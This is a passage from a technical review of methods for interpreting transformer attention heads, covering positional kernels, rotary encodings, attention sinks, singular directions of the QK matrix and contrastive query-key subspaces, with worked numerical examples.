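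They also deleted the heads that scored highest for a relation, up to 150 at a time in most models. In Pythia 12B, this cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while deleting random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks went from 89% to 90%. The effect was less specific for some other relations. Deleting the heads for comparative adjectives, for instance, cut accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20% and on control tasks from 92% to 63%.

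A second version of MAPS works without a list of relations. It finds the tokens that a head's OV matrix amplifies most, collects the top outputs for each, and prompts GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to describe any pattern. Across 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of them. One head mapped units of time to the next larger unit, such as "day" to "month". Human judges agreed with GPT-4o on whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases. Success rates were 60–96% in the middle and upper layers but 20–60% in the early and last layers, perhaps because early heads write information that later layers use but that doesn't correspond to any output token.

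These results show what a head would write if it attended to "France", but not when it would attend there. Elhelo and Geva left the QK matrix out of their analysis and list this as a limitation. Two heads with the same OV matrix could produce capitals in different circumstances, and MAPS would give both the same description.

### When a static table misleads

Token tables fail most clearly when a head responds to something that the token's identity doesn't determine. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" partly because "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time. An induction head should attend to any other name in that place in the same way. The entry for "Aunt" and "Sally" in an embedding table can't express this, because it has the same value wherever the two words appear. The head relies on composition, in which an earlier head writes the relevant information to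 the "Sally" position. McDougall and colleagues could use a table in the eleventh layer only because they had already worked out what the query would contain from the head's behaviour on text.

Tables can also have large entries that don't matter because the two tokens almost never appear together in a text. Sharkey's group noted the same problem for features. In GPT-2 small, a head's 98,304 query and key weights determine all 2.5 billion entries, or about 26,000 entries per weight, so training can't set each entry separately. Training adjusts the weights for pairs that occur in text, and those same weights determine the entries for all other pairs.

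Corpus counts can filter out many such pairs in the first layer, where the inputs are known tokens at known positions. In later layers, the analyst would have to count how often particular combinations of information occur in the residual stream, which requires running the model.

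## Separating position from content and approximating the softmax

A table of token preferences gives the score for a pair of tokens, but an attention weight also depends on the key token's position and on every other token the head can attend to. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) addresses both dependencies in the first layer of GPT-2 small. It splits each head's attention into a positional part and a content part, then, for some heads, replaces the sum in the softmax with a constant.

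### The positional kernel

Fix a query token and its position. Leaving layer normalisation aside for a moment, two of the four terms in a first-layer score then depend only on the key's position, and the other two depend only on which token is there. Let P_j be the sum of the first two at key position j, and T_j the sum of the other two, both already divided by √d. The softmax raises e to the power of the score, which turns the sum into a product:

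e^(P_j + T_j) = e^(P_j) × e^(T_j)

The second factor is the content factor. The first has no natural scale, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so Gibson divides it by its total over all the positions the head can attend to:

kernel_j = e^(P_j) / Σ_m e^(P_m)

This is the positional kernel, and it is an attention pattern in its own right. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the same total gives the actual pattern:

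weight_j = kernel_j × content_j / Σ_m (kernel_m × content_m)

Suppose a head prefers nearby tokens, but the most distant of three tokens has a content factor three times as large as the others:

| Key position | Kernel | Content factor | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 3 (nearest) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 1.4. The products for tokens 1 and 3 are enough to tell whether the head attends more to token 1 than to token 3, but calculating how much attention either token gets also requires the sum, which depends on the rest of the text.

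Layer normalisation spoils this separation because its divisor depends on both the token and its position. Gibson therefore uses approximate keys with two parts. The content part is the exact key the token would have if it were at the query's position. The positional part uses the difference between the position vectors at the key and the query, divided by a typical length that does not depend on the token.

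The content part is accurate for nearby tokens because GPT-2's token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular and the length of the position vectors changes slowly along the text. The typical length is less accurate, since the true length varies by about 20% either way depending on the token. But this error only affects the difference between two position vectors, which shrinks to zero close to the query, where most first-layer heads put most of their attention. Replacing the real keys with the approximate ones typically moves about 5% of a head's attention. Since a head's direct effect on a later neuron is a weighted average over tokens, moving 5% of the attention can change that effect by at most 5% of the gap between the largest and smallest token contributions.

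### What the kernels look like

The kernels in GPT-2 small's first layer come in three shapes, according to *Positional kernels of attention heads*, an earlier post on the same analysis:

| Shape | Heads | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Local, about the last five tokens | 3, 4, 7 | Joining split words and recognising set phrases |
| Slow decay | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Summarising the surrounding text, or finding nearby repeats |
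| Close to uniform | 5, 11 | Finding repeats or summarising over the whole text |

The shapes depend only weakly on the query token and shift with the query's position, so each head can be described as having a single kernel. The kernels also distinguish heads that otherwise look alike. Heads 1, 5 and 10 all attend to earlier copies of the current token, but heads 1 and 10 favour nearby copies, while head 5 attends to copies at almost any distance. In head 1, whose token-token term is very strong, the kernel mainly affects which of several copies the head attends to.

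### When the sum is nearly constant

The sum Σ (kernel × content) is a weighted average of content factors, because the kernel weights add up to one. Averages over many tokens tend to be stable. To make this precise, Gibson models the earlier tokens as independent draws from one distribution. The variance of the sum is then

Var(sum) = Σ_j kernel_j² × Var(content)

and its mean is the mean content factor. (The query token itself is fixed, so strictly its own term drops out of the variance.) A kernel spread evenly over m tokens has a sum of squares of 1/m. The post therefore uses the inverse of the sum of squares as an "effective token count".

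If the content factor's standard deviation equals its mean, the typical relative error from treating the sum as a constant is the square root of the sum of the kernel's squared weights. For a kernel that falls by a factor of e every 50 tokens, the squared weights add up to about 0.01, the same as for an even average over 100 tokens, so the error is about 10%. For a kernel spread evenly over five tokens, they add up to 0.2, and the error is about 45%.

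Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a large error for any distribution with a finite variance. For the slowly decaying kernel, the chance that the sum is off by more than half its mean is at most 4%. For the five-token kernel, the bound is 80%, which is nearly useless. The approximation therefore suits heads with broad kernels and weak content preferences, which the post calls contextual attention heads. It works poorly for heads 3, 4 and 7, although those heads are easy to understand in other ways.

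Related words cluster in real text, so tokens are not independent and the sum varies more than the formula implies. Different kinds of text also have different averages. Gibson checked the sums on real texts with " the" as the query token. They were fairly stable within one text, and across 1,000 random web texts they mostly stayed near a common value. The sums varied most for heads 0, 6 and 8, which give unusually high or low weight to stop words (very common words such as "of"). Code, which has few ordinary stop words, produced outliers for heads 6 and 8. Gibson puts the error for these two heads at up to 25% in ordinary prose, and well below that for the other heads.

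### Six heads as one bag of tokens

With the sums held constant, Gibson could merge heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 into a single "contextual circuit". The six have similar kernels, so one median kernel can stand in for all of them. A calibration text supplies the six sums, measured with " the" as the query token halfway through GPT-2's context window of 1,024 tokens. The combined effect of the heads on the input to a neuron in the first MLP is then approximately

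Σ_j kernel_j × contribution(token at j)

A token's contribution is a sum over the six heads. Each head's term is the token's content factor times the effect of the head's OV output for that token on the neuron, divided by the head's fixed sum. Each term is also divided by the scale of the MLP's layer normalisation, which Gibson treats as a constant. The result is a weighted bag of tokens, in which word order matters only through distance from the query. It works much like naive Bayes, a text classification method in which each word adds its own evidence for or against a topic.

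The contributions depend only on the weights and the six constants, so one can compute them for the whole vocabulary and look for neurons that respond strongly to context. Gibson kept neurons whose 20th-largest contribution was above 5, which left at least 100 of the layer's 3,072. Most had a recognisable theme, such as astronomy, elections, religion or computer code. For a few, the top tokens were only "glitch tokens", odd fragments with no apparent theme.

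Neuron 704 responds to Commonwealth rather than American English. Its largest positive contributions include " favour", " centre" and " BBC", and its most negative include " color", " Center" and " Texas". The calibration text did not activate this neuron, so the finding can't be an accident of that text. The texts that activate the neuron most are less informative, because they are mainly price lists full of "£" signs. The post notes that some automated methods had therefore labelled it a currency neuron.

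To test the circuit, Gibson inserted " the" at each position of a text in turn, ran the model and compared the six heads' actual contribution with the predicted one. Over 1,000 web texts, the median correlation across the selected neurons was 0.95, and the predictions left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. Predictions at single positions were less accurate. In an early version of the analysis, they were often off by about 0.5 in a neuron's input, although they were usually correct about whether the neuron would fire. On the Bible, whose stop words are unusual, the circuit consistently underestimated the input to a neuron for religious text.

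These results are good for such a simple description, but their scope is narrow. Every test used " the" as the query token, and the correlations cover only the part of a neuron's input that comes from the six heads. Errors of 0.5 will largely cancel if later layers average over many positions, but if those layers use exact values at single positions, a bag of tokens is too crude.

### Can the weights be enough?

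Gibson concluded that these heads cannot be fully explained from weights alone, because their softmax sums depend on the surrounding text. This seems right for Gibson's question of what the heads do on typical text.

The missing sum is only one number per head for a given query token and position, and one can get it from a sample of text. In the first layer, one can calculate it by looking up the sample's tokens in the weights, without running the rest of the network. The sum matters when combining several heads because it determines how strongly each contributes. For a guarantee that covers every possible input, one can bound the sum in the worst case instead of using typical text.

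In later layers the method depends much more on running the model. The keys there contain whatever earlier layers have written, so the post estimates the positional part by averaging each head's keys at each position over about 500 texts. This assumes that the average content is the same at every position, which will be false if the model has computed other kinds of position, such as which sentence a token is in. The post treats later kernels only as heuristics. Even so, they fit what was already known about three induction heads in the sixth layer. Those heads have nearly uniform kernels, as expected for heads that match a repeated phrase wherever it occurred.

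### Normalised queries and keys

Some newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, normalise the query and key vectors themselves before taking their dot product. The score is no longer bilinear in the two residual stream vectors, even with layer normalisation held fixed, because the query and key are each divided by a number that depends on their own length.

The query's divisor does little harm to the separation because it is the same for every key. For a fixed query, it only makes the whole pattern sharper or flatter. The key's divisor causes more trouble because, if a key is the sum of a positional part P and a content part E, the divisor depends on the length of P + E, and dividing by it mixes the two again. The separation works only if this length is nearly constant or can be estimated well from one part alone, as with Gibson's approximate keys.

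Rotary encodings avoid this problem, at least in the first layer. They add no position vector to the residual stream, and rotating a key doesn't change its length, so the key's length in that layer depends only on the token. Position enters through the dot product of the query and key.

### Why rotary encodings resist the separation

A rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates the fastest pair by one radian per token and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian. If Δ is the distance from the query back to the key, the query-key product is a sum over pairs f:

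Σ_f |q_f| |k_f| cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f)

Here ω_f is the speed of rotation and φ_f is the angle between the query pair and the key pair before rotation. φ_f depends on content and ω_f Δ depends on position. Because both appear inside the same cosine, the exponentiated score does not split into a positional factor and a content factor.

In a single fast pair, changing the distance can reverse which of two keys scores higher. Let all lengths be 1, with φ = 0 for key A and φ = −3 for key B. At distance 1, A contributes cos(1) = 0.54 and B contributes cos(−2) = −0.42, so A scores higher. At distance 3, A contributes −0.99 and B contributes 1, so B scores higher. Fixed content factors could not produce this reversal. In the slowest pair, the same change of distance alters the angle by only 0.0002 radians, and the order stays the same.

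Gibson left rotary models out for this reason, noting that a head could in principle look for repeated tokens at even positions and act as an induction head at odd ones. A first look at the Pythia models, which use rotary encodings, did not rule out such behavior. The earlier post was more optimistic. It suggested letting the kernel depend on the key as well as the query, and reported that the dependence on the key is often weak.

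How bad the problem is depends on which rotation speeds a head uses. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the lengths of the query and key pairs in Google's Gemma 7B. On average, the slowest pairs were by far the longest at every layer, so most of the matching happens in pairs where rotation has little effect over short distances. The fastest pairs were prominent mainly in the first and last layers. Two first-layer heads that used them heavily were purely positional, with one attending to the current token and the other to the token before it.

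A previous-token head can use identical keys at every position and a query that is the same vector rotated back by one step. After the rotary encoding is applied, the query lines up only with the key one position earlier. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head can attend to the previous token arbitrarily sharply with rotary encodings, and cannot do so without position encoding. They also showed that, contrary to a common belief, rotary scores need not decay with distance, because for any query and any distance, some key gives the highest score at exactly that distance.

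Other heads depend on both position and content. One Gemma head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token of the text. It uses fast pairs to detect the position, and Barbero and colleagues believe that a band of slow pairs makes it attend to the first token by default. A rule describing this head has to combine position and content, such as "an apostrophe, one token back".

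The slow pairs aren't fully independent of position either. A pair turning at 0.0001 radians per token makes about two full turns over 128,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues left the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated in a 2-billion-parameter model. Perplexity fell slightly on one dataset, from 4.463 to 4.441, and was almost unchanged on another, so those rotations were evidently unnecessary in that model.

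### Getting part of the separation back

Some models leave part of each query and key unrotated by design. *Tucker Attention* (2026) describes DeepSeek's version, in which the score is the sum of an unrotated part and a rotated part. Exponentiating the score gives a product of two factors, one that depends only on content and one that still mixes content with distance.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applied such a split to a head that finds the opening bracket matching a closing one. The head has 192 unrotated and 64 rotated coordinates. The matching bracket was its most-attended token in 17.6% of cases with the full score, 15.3% with the unrotated part alone, and 0.04% with the rotated part alone. Replacing the key at the matching bracket with one for a different type of bracket at the same position cut the attention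 there from 0.18 to 0.06. Content evidently accounts for most of this head's ability to find the matching bracket, though the head often attends most to another token.

Fully rotated heads may also have an approximate kernel. *TriAttention* (2026), a method for saving memory during long answers, relies on the observation that before rotation, a head's queries are nearly the same for all tokens, as are its keys. Replacing the queries and keys with their averages turns the formula above into a fixed curve of score against distance. This curve is the rotary counterpart of a positional kernel, and estimating it requires only a calibration dataset.

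In Qwen3-8B, a measure of concentration that equals 1 when all vectors are identical was above 0.95 for about 90% of heads, whether the text was mathematics, code or chat. But the curves predicted attention scores less accurately than this might suggest. Across three model families, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 per head, with averages above 0.5. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance unexplained. Even with a concentration of 0.95, vectors of equal length would typically differ from their average by about 31% of that length, so content could still affect the scores considerably.

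Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, classify heads by a test that needs no formula for the score. When the tokens are shuffled, a positional head's weights stay in place, while a symbolic head's weights move with the tokens. In Gibson's terms, a positional head has a constant content factor and a symbolic head has a uniform kernel. They trained small rotary models with one head per layer on two puzzles. In one, each number in a sequence specifies how many steps to go back, and in the other, the model has to follow matching letters. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic.

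The number puzzle also shows that a head can be positional without having one fixed kernel. When the query token is "2", the head attends two positions back, and when it is "4", four positions back. The query token determines this head's kernel completely, whereas GPT-2's first-layer kernels hardly depend on the query token. Urrutia and colleagues found that models could solve the letter puzzle on much longer sequences than they could the number puzzle, which fits their theoretical result that positional mechanisms are less robust to length.

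### The first token and the sum

An attention sink adds one large term to the softmax sum, which reduces every other token's weight by the same factor. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured attention in layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 small (counting from one) on texts of 40 tokens. For tokens in the second half of a text, 56% of attention went to the first position. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a larger model, with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 47% of attention on average and 83% in one layer.

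In GPT-2, the cause in these layers is mostly position, which acts through the query bias. The first layer's MLP turns the position vector for position 1 into extreme values in three of the residual stream's 768 coordinates. In most later heads, the key weights map these three coordinates onto the direction of the query bias, and the first position gets a high score from every query. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by changing the model and measuring attention to the first position again:

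| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Erase the first token's embedding, keep its position vector | 56% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 2% |
| Remove the query biases | 25% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28% |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 37% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56% |

The second row shows that the identity of the first token does not cause the sink. The sink therefore belongs in the positional kernel of these heads, not in the content factor. This account is incomplete, since much of the sink remains when the query biases are removed. It also cannot be general, because sinks appear in models without query biases, without MLPs or without position encodings.

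Rotary models seem to direct attention to the first token in a different way. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* that queries and keys in Llama 3 8B form two tight clusters that point away from each other, so a typical query-key product is negative. The first token's key is unusually short, so its product with any query is close to zero. This is higher than the typical product, so the first token gets the most attention by default. A token that matches the query only needs a product above zero to draw attention away from the first token.

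Suppose 1,000 ordinary tokens score −8 and the sink scores 0. The ordinary tokens add only 0.34 to the softmax sum and the sink adds 1, so the sink gets 75% of the attention. If one more token matches and scores 2, it adds 7.39 to the sum and gets 85% of the attention, while the sink's share drops to 11%. The sum has risen from 1.34 to 8.72, so a constant measured when no token matched would be too small by a factor of more than six when one does. Approximating the sum with a constant suits heads that average over a text, but not heads that attend mostly to a sink and occasionally retrieve a token.

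For this reason, *Positional kernels of attention heads* excludes the first few tokens when computing kernels for later layers and tracks those tokens' share of attention separately. The share indicates how active the head is, and the kernel describes where the remaining attention goes.

Rotation also limits how far such a description holds. Wertheimer and colleagues found that on inputs longer than those used in training, rotation spreads the two clusters until they overlap. Ordinary keys then start getting positive scores by chance, and the sink stops working. A softmax sum calibrated on short texts could therefore be badly wrong on very long ones, even if the content is similar.

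Researchers disagree about what sinks are for. One common view is that they slow the mixing of information between positions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds a reason why the first token takes this role. Under the causal mask it can attend only to itself, so no other token changes its vector, while every later token can attend to it. On this view the sink only absorbs attention. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, cites recent evidence that the sink also carries global information that affects the output. If so, an analyst who treats the first token as a constant in the denominator would miss part of what the head reads.

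## Low-dimensional subspaces shared by queries and keys

Even with position set aside, the content of a query or key is a vector of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers. If only a few directions in that space matter for a given match, those directions are enough to describe it. Finding them takes care because a head could behave the same way with different numbers in these vectors, and even with different angles between its keys.

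### Why single coordinates have no meaning

Rotating queries and keys together, or doubling one and halving the other, belongs to a much larger family of changes that leave the scores alone. Take any invertible square matrix M the size of the head dimension. Replace W_K with M W_K, and W_Q with (M⁻¹)^T W_Q. The QK matrix is then

W_Q^T M⁻¹ M W_K = W_Q^T W_K

so every score stays the same, although M may have mixed all the coordinates together.

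The similarity between two keys is just as arbitrary. The keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate of every key by 10 and dividing the second coordinate of every query by 10 lowers the cosine to 0.10 without changing the scores. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises this objection to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting keys it selects using cosines. KeyDiff would delete different keys from two versions of a model that behave identically. The paper proposes comparing two keys by how much the score changes, on average, when one replaces the other. That measure doesn't depend on M, but it requires a sample of real queries.

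Rotary encodings remove most of this freedom because they put a rotation between W_Q^T and W_K, which in general stops M⁻¹ and M from cancelling. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that, within each pair of coordinates that rotate together, one can still rotate the pair, or stretch it in the keys and shrink it in the queries. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that queries and keys have no other freedom of this kind. In a rotary model, the contribution of the fastest-rotating pair to a score is therefore well defined, but the individual coordinates in that pair have no fixed meaning.

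Bento also derives a number, ρ, that is the same for all equivalent versions of a head. It measures how much the rotation changes the QK matrix, relative to the size of the unrotated matrix, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four rotary models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads tended to have a low ρ. The rank correlation between ρ and a standard induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads were always among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ. Computing ρ requires no forward pass, but ρ measures what a head's weights allow rather than what the head does on real text, and many heads with a low ρ are not induction heads.

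### Singular directions of the QK matrix

The SVD avoids the problem of M because it works on the product W_QK. With u_n and v_n for the paired query and key directions and σ_n for their singular values, the score (times √d) is

x_q^T W_QK x_k = Σ_n σ_n (x_q · u_n)(v_n · x_k)

The query token's component along u_1 never interacts with the key token's component along v_2. The product of two components is positive when both are positive or both are negative, so one pair of directions can raise the attention score for two quite different matches.

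In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) applied this to models that cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Many of the pairs were easy to interpret. For example, some linked one part of an object with another, or an object with its background. To summarise a layer, they measured the cosine between u_n and v_n, which is high if the head matches similar patches. In most of the 16 models, the cosine was high in early layers and fell in later ones, though in some it rose again near the end.

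Their average gave more weight to pairs with large singular values, on the assumption that these matter more. A follow-up by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, gives reason to doubt this. It splits each patch's vector into an average over all images at that position and a remainder that depends on the image, then measures how much each singular pair draws on each of the two parts. In DINOv2, a model trained without labels, pairs with small singular values increasingly carried information about image content in deeper layers.

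Pan and colleagues also left out the bias terms because these do not depend on the input. Leaving out the key bias does not affect the attention pattern, but a query bias can change it, as it does in GPT-2. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) includes the biases by appending a constant 1 to each input vector and adding a row and a column to the QK matrix before taking the SVD.

### Large in the weights, or used by the data

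Each pair of singular vectors contributes its singular value, times the query token's component along one vector, times the key token's component along the other. Suppose a head has two pairs, with singular values of 10 and 1. If both tokens have components of 0.1 along the first pair and 3 along the second, the first contributes 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the second contributes 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, so ranking the pairs by singular value alone would put them in the wrong order.

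Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when singular directions correspond to features. They trained a toy model with one attention head that stores 20 features in ten dimensions. The head should attend when the query token contains feature 0 and the key token contains feature 1. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose query direction matched feature 0 and whose key direction matched feature 1. With 20 such pairs among 100 features, all 20 pairs still lined up with singular directions.

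They also proved a version of the single-pair result. When the features spread evenly in all directions, the trained singular directions are exactly the two features. When features overlap, the directions tilt to reduce false matches with other features. Singular directions are always perpendicular to one another, so several features can line up with them only if those features are nearly perpendicular. In the toy model, training made the features nearly perpendicular. When Franco and colleagues instead fixed the features and spread them as unevenly as SAE features in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75.

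Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the experiment tested a consequence. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features line up with singular directions, a few terms of the sum should account for the attention. The experiment measured the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, because a term that is equal for every key does not change the attention weights. It used heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to completing sentences about people such as Mary and John.

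In the Pythia heads, one to four terms were usually enough to reach the total. Often the largest terms came from among the smallest singular values. This count is somewhat generous, because it allows large negative terms to be left out: if the terms are 5, 3, −4 and −2, the total is 2 and the first term alone exceeds it. A second measure, based on the absolute size of the terms, does not have this flaw. It also showed attention becoming concentrated in fewer terms over training, and the effect vanished when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular directions while keeping the singular values. So the directions themselves matter, at least in these heads. (Others have used singular directions to trace signals from one head to another.)

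The SVD gives an unlabeled list of candidate directions from the weights alone, but finding which of them a head uses on a given text takes a forward pass on that text. Some heads may use nearly all of the directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) predicts this for heads that check whether two tokens are identical, since any token in the vocabulary may have to match itself.

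### Contrasting matched and mismatched keys

Lee and colleagues instead start with a feature chosen by the analyst, such as the category of an item in a list. Their method then finds the directions in which the head's queries and keys encode that feature. It uses the query and key vectors instead of the higher-dimensional residual stream.

For each query q, one collects a matched key, which has the same value of the feature as the query, and a mismatched key, which has a different value. Everything else about the two keys should be the same, or at least vary in the same way. Multiplying q by the transpose of a key gives a square table of products, one for each query coordinate and key coordinate. The method averages these tables over many examples and subtracts:

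ΔC = E[q k^T | matched] − E[q k^T | mismatched]

Lee and colleagues call the two averages covariances, loosely, since they do not subtract the means first.

To see why the difference isolates the feature, let z_1 be the feature and z_2 everything else, and suppose both enter the vectors linearly:

q = W_Q (B_1 z_1 + B_2 z_2) and k = W_K (A_1 z_1′ + A_2 z_2′)

The primes mark the key's values. Expanding q k^T gives four terms. The term with z_2 and z_2′ is the same for matched and mismatched keys, so it cancels. The two mixed terms average to zero if z_1 and z_2 are independent and have mean zero. This leaves

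ΔC = W_Q B_1 (E[z_1 z_1^T] − E[z_1 z_1′^T]) A_1^T W_K^T

where z_1′ is now the mismatched value. An SVD of ΔC then gives a set of directions for the feature in query space and a corresponding set in key space. To estimate the feature's rank, Lee and colleagues count how many singular values it takes to account for 99% of the sum of their squares.

### A task with known answers

The first test of the method used a task where the right answer was known. A single head received 16 vectors, each containing a label and two hidden codes, z_1 and z_2, whose entries were plus or minus one. A selector vector contained the codes of one of the 16, embedded in a different way, and the head had to find the matching vector and output its label. A second version used continuous codes. The codes had between 2 and 12 entries, and the head dimension was 8 or 16.

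When the head dimension was large enough to hold both codes together, the method recovered the rank of each. When z_1 had three entries, for example, it could take eight values, and the keys and queries projected onto the recovered directions fell into the same eight clusters, at the corners of a cube.

As a causal test, Lee and colleagues exchanged only the components in the recovered subspaces between the key the head attended to and another key. Exchanging the components for both codes moved all the attention to the other key. Exchanging components in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention.

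When the head had too few dimensions to keep the codes separate, it compressed them into shared dimensions. Entries of z_1 in the query then interacted with entries of z_2 in the key, and the method no longer recovered the true ranks. Lee and colleagues suspect that the softmax makes this compression possible, since the right key only has to score higher than the rest. It is an open question how often heads in language models compress codes this way.

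Even without crowding, the feature an analyst defines may not be the unit the head uses. With continuous codes, the head matched each entry of z_1 as a separate feature. The method still returned one subspace for z_1 because the researchers had defined matched and mismatched keys by z_1 as a whole.

### Categories in filter heads

For their first test in language models, Lee and colleagues chose a known behaviour. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had found heads in the middle layers of Llama-70B that attend to the items in a list that fit a question, such as "find the fruit". They saved the queries of 79 such heads at the end of one prompt and inserted them into a prompt with a different list and a different question. In 86% of cases the model then favoured the item that fitted the first question.

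When the keys of that item and an unrelated one were also swapped, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. The query therefore specifies what to look for, and each key encodes what kind of thing its item is. The inserted queries worked for questions about meaning, but for questions about sound, which asked about rhymes, they succeeded only 4% of the time.

Lee and colleagues looked for the directions behind this in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. They wrote 2,000 prompts, picked the three heads that most favoured the right items, and contrasted items in the requested category with items in other categories. ΔC had rank one for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. A 128-dimensional head thus encodes "fruit" along one direction in its queries and one in its keys.

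They then swapped the components of two keys within the five-dimensional space that these directions span. Attention shifted, for example, from the fruits towards an animal, and it shifted far more than when they swapped components in a random five-dimensional space. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use something outside the five directions. The researchers ran the same kind of test on Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

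A category subspace explains a head's attention only in some prompts. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that inserting the query has almost no effect if the question comes before the list. The model can then mark matching items as it processes them and retrieve the marked item at the end. Explaining attention in terms of "fruit" would be mostly wrong for that prompt, even though the words and weights are the same as when the question comes after the list.

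### Order and identity

The other test used prompts such as "The hat is in box O. The jam is in box Z. Which box is the jam in?" *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) had shown that models answer such questions using three mechanisms at once. One uses the order of the pairs (jam is in the second pair, so the model retrieves the second box). Another, called the lexical mechanism, uses the identity of the object. The third points directly at the answer, which an earlier step has found. In lists of 20 groups, order determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle.

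Lee and colleagues used different contrasts to separate order from identity. To isolate order, they asked about the same object in every prompt and shuffled its place in the list. To isolate identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the object with a different one.

| Feature | Matched key | Mismatched key | Rank in Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Item in the requested category | Item in another category | 1 |
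| Order | Box in the same place as the object asked about | Box in another place | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity | Box of the object asked about | Box of the substitute object in the copy | Usually 9 or 10 |

The ranks levelled off as the number of objects increased, so they do not simply reflect how many objects were in the prompts. Swapping either the order components or the identity components of two keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to another one. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping components in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The order directions also worked for objects that were not in the prompts used to find those directions.

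### How much of a score the subspaces explain

These subspaces can be used to split an individual score into parts. Lee and colleagues project the query onto the order subspace, project what is left onto the identity subspace, and keep the remainder. Multiplying each part by a key gives three contributions that add up exactly to the score. In their example, the head relied more on identity than on order, and part of the score came from neither subspace. Some wrong boxes also received a contribution from one of the two subspaces, an error that the softmax can hide.

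The size of that remainder can be misleading, because only its variation between tokens affects attention. Where the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever comes first. The shares also depend on the arbitrary choice of M, because stretching query space changes which directions are perpendicular to a subspace. The rank given by the 99% rule depends on M too, although the exact rank of ΔC does not. In Llama, rotary encoding restricts the stretching to whole coordinate pairs, which reduces this dependence but does not remove it.

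The more basic limitation is that the analyst must name the feature beforehand. Someone who had not thought of order would not have built the contrast for it, and its contribution would have stayed in the remainder. From the remainder, the analyst can tell that something is missing but not what it is. The method also relies heavily on running the model. Finding a subspace took 2,000 or 3,000 prompts, and applying it to a new text still requires a forward pass to get the query and keys.

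### Matching one curve to another

Some features represent quantities, and a head may need to compare two of them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to compute the number of characters in the current line and the length of earlier lines from tokens alone.

The model represents the character count as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages, which form a twisting curve within those dimensions. Replacing the six-dimensional component for one count with that for another changed where the model broke the line. At each newline token, the model represents the width of the line that has just ended as a position on a second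 curve.

To compare the curves, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each possible count and width, and used the classifiers' weight vectors as directions. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and an equal width had a cosine of at most about 0.25. They then multiplied the count directions by one head's W_Q and the width directions by its W_K. The cosine rose to almost 1, and the best match was now between a count and a slightly larger width, rather than an equal one. The head therefore attends to the earlier newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

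In a simplified version, each count and each width is a point on a circle, with one degree per character, and the QK matrix rotates the counts forward by 5 degrees. The product is cos(width − count − 5°), which is largest when exactly five characters remain. One dimension would not be enough for this, because the matrix could only multiply the two numbers. At a count of 45, a width of 80 would then score higher than a width of 50, even though it leaves 35 characters instead of five.

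The circle's peak is broad, and the product is still cos(30°) = 0.87 with 35 characters remaining. The extra bends of a curve in six dimensions narrow the peak, but they also create weaker peaks at other distances. The softmax suppresses most of these.

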